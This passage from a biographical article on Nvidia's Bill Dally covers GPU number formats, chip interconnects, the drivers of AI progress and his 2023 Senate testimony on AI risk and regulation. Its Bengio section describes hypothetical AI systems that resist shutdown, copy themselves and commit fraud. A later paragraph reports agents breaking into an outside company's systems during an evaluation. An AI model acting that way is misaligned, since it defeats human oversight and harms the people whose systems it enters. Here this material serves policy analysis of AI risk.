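Four bits can represent only 16 values, and simply rounding a network's numbers to short formats can make it much less accurate. In the EIE tests, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 80.3 to 53 percent with simple eight-bit arithmetic. Dally's group helped make four-bit numbers usable with two techniques.

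The first technique is to give small groups of numbers their own scale. Engineers used to choose one scale for a whole layer of a network, so a few large weights forced wide gaps between the values available to all the others. Blackwell's four-bit format, NVFP4, has a separate eight-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers. This adds half a bit per number and, by Dally's estimate, gains about one bit of precision. The second technique is to clip outliers. If nearly all weights lie between −0.2 and 0.2 but a few reach 0.8, treating those few as 0.2 allows all 16 values that four bits can represent to lie in the range where most of the weights are. This makes the outliers less accurate but improves the accuracy of the other weights. Dally said that with the best clipping point, four bits are almost as good as six.

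The 5,000-fold figure compares 32-bit arithmetic on Kepler with four-bit arithmetic on Blackwell and counts multiplications by zero that Blackwell skips, so it is not a speed-up on any fixed task. Programs that need 32-bit precision gain much less, as do networks that have not been pruned into the right pattern. Without the factors for number format and sparsity, the gain is about 78-fold, and half of that comes from putting a second die in the package. But the gain is real for the many networks that still work well in four bits. Dally acknowledged that the easy steps are over and that going below four bits will be harder than going from 32 to 16.

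His group is also studying logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent. Multiplying two of them requires only an addition, and the worst rounding error is 9 percent for both large and small values, compared with 13 percent for a comparable floating-point format. Adding them is harder because the chip has to convert them first. Dally's solution is to sort thousands of products into a few running totals and convert only those totals at the end. He said the format had not caught on commercially because floating point is almost as good.

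### Links between chips

Dally estimates that the computation needed to train a leading AI model grew 10-million-fold between 2012 and about 2024. Individual GPUs became 5,000 times faster, so the remaining factor of 2,000 has to come from using many GPUs together, which brought him back to the subject of his thesis.

Around 2012 he applied to the US Department of Energy for money to develop a network for GPUs. The department wanted Nvidia to pay 40 percent of the cost. Dally recalled in his 2025 keynote that Huang refused because Nvidia was a GPU company and did not do networking. The department then paid for all of it. The project produced the first NVLink, a fast connection between GPUs, and the first NVSwitch, which joins many such connections. Product teams took over both before the researchers had finished.

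NVLink and its switches are now central to Nvidia's business because the largest language models do not fit on one GPU. A Blackwell GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink, and one cabinet connects 72 of these GPUs. The switches can also add the numbers passing through them. This halves the traffic when GPUs combine their results during training, because each GPU sends its numbers once and gets the sum back.

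Another project, published in 2013, was ground-referenced signalling, a way to link chips a short distance apart. Fast links normally use a pair of wires for each signal, but this method uses one, which doubles the data each pin can carry. The research version used about half a picojoule per bit, and Nvidia raised this to about one to make the product more robust. Dally estimated that an ordinary PCI Express link uses five or six. Nvidia uses the technique to connect its Grace CPU to its Hopper GPU. Dally's circuit researchers also developed the link between Blackwell's two dies.

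The optical work has taken longer. In 2019 Dally described a target of two terabits per second for each millimetre of chip edge, at two picojoules per bit. In a 2020 keynote reported by Nvidia, he said NVLink's speed could double once or perhaps twice more before electrical signalling "runs out of gas". His group was working with Columbia University on sending dozens of signals down one optical fibre, each in a different colour of light, as telephone companies do over long distances. In June 2026 copper cables still connected the GPUs inside Nvidia's cabinet, and Dally said the company packs the GPUs tightly to keep the cables short.

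His more recent network research gives up some capacity to reduce delay. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and when a user wants the fastest possible answer, most of the delay comes from communication. Computer Weekly (2026) reported that Dally said at Nvidia's 2026 conference that his group was testing simpler routers, which run at 200 gigabits per second instead of 400 but don't need elaborate error correction. He wanted to reduce a router's delay to below 50 nanoseconds, the same figure he had hoped a redesigned torus routing chip would reach in 1986.

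### Should theory count the cost of moving data?

Dally has also tried to change how computer scientists judge algorithms. They usually count steps, and the standard models count an addition and a read from memory as one step each. In a 2022 article in *Communications of the ACM*, he argued that this has become badly misleading because moving data now takes far more time and energy than arithmetic. He wanted the models to give data a location and to count moving it as more work the farther it goes.

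The EIE paper reports that adding two 32-bit integers took 0.1 picojoules and a read from external memory took 640, so two steps that count as equal in theory differed in energy by a factor of 6,400. An algorithm that does twice as much arithmetic but keeps its data nearby can easily be the better one, even though counting steps would rank it second.

Uzi Vishkin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who has long worked on the theory of parallel algorithms, replied in the same issue. He argued that the main obstacle to parallel computing was that too few people can program the machines, and that asking programmers to track where their data is would make this worse. He wanted designers to build hardware that runs algorithms from the simple model well.

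Dally and Vishkin were partly concerned with different kinds of programs. Dally's position is strong for neural networks, because a few specialists can arrange the data movement once, in a library such as cuDNN, and other programmers can use it without thinking about the problem. Vishkin's objection has more force for irregular programs that no library covers, where each programmer would have to do that work alone. But even on the kind of hardware Vishkin wanted, fetching distant data would still take time and energy, however simple the programming.

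### The prizes of 2025

In 2025 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia awarded Dally a Benjamin Franklin Medal for his work on computer architecture. That year he also won the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, for modern machine learning, which he shared with Huang, Hinton, Bengio, Fei-Fei Li, John Hopfield and Yann LeCun. Dally and Huang were honoured for hardware, while the others had worked on algorithms or, in Li's case, on ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures used to train AlexNet.

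## What has he said about AI's progress, its risks and its regulation?

Dally has talked about AI's progress mostly in lectures to engineers and students, where he attributes it largely to hardware. His fullest public statement on risk and regulation is his September 2023 testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Nvidia.

### What drives progress

Dally compares the rise of modern AI to a fire that needed fuel, air and a spark. The algorithms came first. Researchers in the 1980s already had backpropagation, a way of working out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error so that the computer can correct it. Large sets of labelled pictures followed in the late 2000s. The spark was enough computing power to train a large network in a reasonable time. AlexNet, which learned by backpropagation and won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, trained on two Nvidia GPUs for about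 two weeks. Dally gave this account in Singapore on 20 May 2026, according to NUS Newsroom's *The engine behind the AI revolution* (the online transcript carries a June date).

He also holds that hardware has set the pace of AI's progress ever since. Faster GPUs, and more of them working together, supplied the 10-million-fold increase in training computation between 2012 and about 2024. The newest models needed roughly ten times more again, he said in Singapore. An undated abstract for his talk in the University of Illinois' *ECE 500* puts the current growth at 16-fold a year. A 10-million-fold increase over 12 years averages a little under fourfold a year, so either growth has sped up a great deal or the higher figure covers only a short period.

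The easiest way to use many GPUs is to give each one a copy of the model and a different part of the training data. After every batch, the GPUs exchange their changes to the weights, so each copy learns from all the data. To use even more GPUs, engineers also split up a single copy. For example, they can cut a matrix into four bands, have four GPUs each do a quarter of the multiplication, and then combine the results. They can also put different layers of the network on different GPUs.

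Dally's figures show that leading models used vastly more computation, but they don't measure how good the models were, so they can't show how much of AI's improvement came from the extra computation. By his own account, AI's progress needed all three ingredients, so calling the GPU the missing one only means that it arrived last. Even that is debatable, because Nvidia had sold GPUs that could run general programs since 2006, before ImageNet existed, although those chips were slower than the ones that trained AlexNet.

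The algorithms also kept developing after the 1980s. In *Testimony of Bill Dally*, his written statement to the Senate, Dally (2023) dated the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, to five years after AlexNet. When a questioner in Singapore raised the efficiency of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, he credited its engineers with two ideas that cut the arithmetic a model needs. He added that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from AlexNet's era, had beaten the larger VGG with about a tenth of the operations. "A lot of the efficiency gain is coming from better models," he said, according to the transcript in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. Ordinary software tuning also made Nvidia's H100 chip two and a half to three times faster on a standard set of tests in six months, with no change to the hardware.

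Computing power, then, seems to have been necessary and often the limiting factor, but it doesn't seem fair to credit it alone with the AI revolution. The contributions are also hard to separate. Another questioner mentioned the "hardware lottery", the idea that an algorithm can succeed because it happens to suit the available chips. Dally thought this was good for Nvidia, because researchers who design algorithms for its GPUs then buy more of them. He replied "Why would we want to?" when asked how one might break the pattern.

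He expects demand to keep growing. At an event described in the Computer History Museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush* (2026), he contrasted AI with the supercomputing boom of the 1990s, when start-ups counted on markets that never fully appeared. The audience named energy as the biggest obstacle to deploying more AI, and the speakers largely agreed.

### AI as a chip designer

In March 2026 Dally discussed the future of AI with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, at Nvidia's conference in San Jose. He asked Dean how close the industry was to a model that could run experiments and train its own successor. Dean said it was "not quite there yet", Computer Weekly reported. Dally took his own examples from chip design.

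Engineers build chips from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as logic gates. Nvidia has to redraw all 2,500 to 3,000 of them whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process, which used to take eight people about ten months. It now uses NVCell, a program based on reinforcement learning, in which software tries many options and learns from a score for each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, NVCell does the work overnight on one GPU. Dally said the results were better than the human designs. He also said a similar system for other circuits produces "totally bizarre" layouts that are 20 or 30 percent better than people's.

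Nvidia also trained language models, including ChipNeMo, on its internal design documents. Junior engineers can ask ChipNeMo how a part of a GPU works, so senior engineers don't have to explain it. It can also summarise bug reports and send them to the right designer.

Dally said he would love to have an AI design a new GPU while he went skiing for a couple of days, but that this was "a long way" off. One of the slowest stages is verification, where engineers check that a design works before manufacturing. AI helps with this, but Nvidia still has to emulate its designs and run tests.

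NVCell's saving is very large for that one task but small compared with the work of designing a whole GPU. Eight people for ten months is just under seven person-years. In the Singapore transcript's list of figures, designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, so NVCell saves about 0.2 percent of the labour. The saving may matter more for the schedule, if other work has to wait for the cells. The comparison also leaves out the time Nvidia spent building NVCell.

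### Coding and hardware jobs

Dally expects AI to affect programmers sooner than chip designers. According to the summary that accompanies the Singapore transcript, he predicted that AI agents will take over entry-level coding jobs while opportunities in hardware grow. The NUS School of Computing's own report, *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026), quotes him only on the second of these points: "Hardware design still requires substantial human creativity."

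This was a change of emphasis from 2023, when he told the Senate that AI would ease a shortage of programmers by making them more productive. He also promised then that AI would never replace doctors or nurses.

His optimism about hardware is slightly at odds with his praise for circuits that no human would have thought of. One possible explanation is that those circuits come from problems with a clear score, such as area or speed, whereas nobody has a simple score for what a new chip should do. Consistent with this, he told young engineers at the Computer History Museum event to master a field in which people use computers, learn broadly and work with AI as a partner, because deciding what to build was becoming more important than carrying out every detail by hand.

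### The Senate testimony

Dally testified on 12 September 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had proposed licences for companies developing high-risk AI and an independent body to oversee them. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, testified alongside Dally.

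Dally argued that an uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) is "science fiction, not reality". He described an AI as a program that takes an input and produces an output, and that its builders train for a task they choose. A system that answers questions might explain how to fly an aircraft, but it can't fly one unless somebody connects it to the controls. In his view, an AI therefore has only the power that people give it, and they can require human approval for any action.

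Shortly before this in his written statement, he conceded that frontier models, by which he meant future models far beyond those of 2023, may have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect. He wrote that developers must not release them before they are safe and do exactly what people want. But if a model can have abilities that its builders neither planned nor noticed, it is not limited to what they trained it to do. His argument then has to depend on the other limit, the connections people give the model.

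Blumenthal replied that science fiction "has a way of coming true" and asked how to prevent that. Dally corrected him, saying he had applied the term to general AI that escapes control, not to autonomous AI, which people already used in vehicles. He proposed keeping a human between the model's output and any grievous harm. With people in the critical loops, he said, AI would not shut down the power grid or make aircraft fall out of the sky.

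Autonomous vehicles are an awkward example for this remedy, because a driverless car steers and brakes without human approval and would be useless if a person had to approve every turn. People have similar reasons to remove human approval from many other systems, since it takes time and costs money. Dally showed that people can keep control of what an AI does, at least while they understand what they have connected it to, but he gave much less reason to think that they will always do so.

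### What he wanted governments to regulate

Dally was open to regulating AI. He wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should" need licences, as medicine, banking and flying already do. In his spoken statement, he said only that they "could" need licences "when necessary". The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). He also announced that Nvidia was endorsing the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. He called for international norms that include every major power, because he thought safety rules would not work without them.

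Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which models should need a licence. Dally wanted that to depend on how a model is used. A model that chooses a medical procedure can lead to a death, while one that controls a building's temperature can at worst waste power or leave people uncomfortable. He thought governments could regulate the use and deployment of models but would struggle to regulate their creation, because developers could train them in another country and carry even a very large one on a USB drive.

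Smith went further and wanted the government to certify the most advanced models before their release, much as it certifies new airliners. The difference matters for the general-purpose models Dally had been cautious about. These have no single use, so a regulator who looks only at uses could miss a dangerous ability until somebody finds a use for it. Dally's approach would burden academics and start-ups less, which was one of his reasons for preferring it.

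On political deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images), he favoured labels for AI-generated content and digital signatures for genuine recordings. He thought an outright ban would set a dangerous precedent, because such content is still speech.

### Bengio's opposing case

Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the 2025 engineering prize with Dally, testified before the same subcommittee seven weeks before him. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) had already addressed the step on which Dally's argument depends. He wrote that AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model carry out a series of actions, had shown how easily people could turn a question-answering system into one that acts on the internet with no human in the loop.

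Bengio's deeper worry was about goals. He compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. No contract covers every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. An AI might likewise work out that it can't achieve its goal if someone turns it off, and so resist being turned off. With internet access, a bank account and superhuman skill at hacking, it might copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud or pay people to do things for it.

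These were scenarios, and Bengio acknowledged great uncertainty about the most extreme risks. He agreed with Dally that human decisions play a critical part in any such harm. Both wanted to limit what AI systems can act on, but Bengio did not trust those limits to be enough. He wanted independent audits, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and bans on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe.

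Dally's example of a model that only answers questions is out of date, as his own later descriptions of AI show. In Singapore he said that a typical system was now a team of agents with their own memory and tools, and that a user could give them a command and come back a day later. At the March conference he said he hoped to run fairly large models at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second. A person could still approve an important action by such a system, but could not follow every step that led to it.

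The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in an evaluation had broken into an outside company's systems. This is strong evidence against Dally's claim that an AI "resides exactly where we put it", because breaking in lets an AI reach systems that nobody meant to connect it to. It does not show that AI is uncontrollable in general or has permanently seized power. People built those agents, started them and gave them the means to act on other computers. Saying that the agents affected only what their outputs could reach offers little comfort, because that is true of any program, including a computer virus.

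The "science fiction" claim is best read as Dally's view in September 2023, before most of this evidence existed. The Computer History Museum's account of his remarks three years later covers demand, energy and careers, but not loss of control.

### Does anyone control a chokepoint?

Dally also told the senators that no nation, "and certainly no company", controls a chokepoint in AI development, a point where one supplier could cut everyone else off. This issue directly affected Nvidia's business, because the Biden administration had begun to block sales of some high-performance chips to China in October 2022, and Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal also called for export controls.

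When Blumenthal compared these controls to the rules on nuclear technology, Dally answered that other companies in America, Asia and Europe could also make AI chips. He said customers who couldn't buy from Nvidia would buy from them. Programmers would then write software for the rival chips, which would become the standard, and America would lose its lead. He acknowledged that the government had to weigh this against national security and the abuse of the technology.

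The point about software is the strongest part of this argument, and Nvidia's history supports it, since CUDA helped make its GPUs the usual choice for AI. But that history also suggests that customers can't switch quickly, and Dally said that American products might be the most efficient and the easiest to use. Export controls can therefore have an effect even if a country could eventually manage without these products, because losing access to them would slow it down or raise its costs.

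His claim is also hard to reconcile with his account of progress. If hardware limits how fast AI can advance, the supplier of the best hardware has considerable influence over who advances fastest. Both statements can be true if there are several good suppliers, but both also suit Nvidia, which benefits when customers see its products as indispensable and regulators see them as replaceable. That is a reason to check his claims against other evidence, though not to dismiss them.

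Smith agreed that the argument deserved weight, but he did not want to look back one day and say that Microsoft had done something bad because somebody else would have done it anyway. He listed Nvidia's GPUs first among three technologies he thought America led the world in, and suggested allowing exports to trusted data centres that know who their customers are. Elsewhere in the hearing, Dally said that Nvidia tried to sell to people with good commercial purposes and did not want anyone to use its technology for oppression.

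### President Biden's science council

Dally also advised the government as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) under Joe Biden. The White House's archived profile, *William Dally*, confirms his membership, which Applied Materials dates from 2021. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) lists him in its working group on AI, together with the mathematician Terence Tao and Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD. That April the council recommended ways to speed up scientific research with AI while reducing its risks, according to the White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Supercharging Research* (2024). The report was a collective work, so it is weak evidence of Dally's own opinions.

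His service on Biden's council almost certainly ended in January 2025, although Applied Materials' profile still describes it in the present tense. President Trump's order of 20 January, in the Federal Register (2025), revoked the order that had set up the council. Three days later he created a new council with the same name in the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists the first 13 people he appointed to it, who include Su and Jensen Huang but not Dally.
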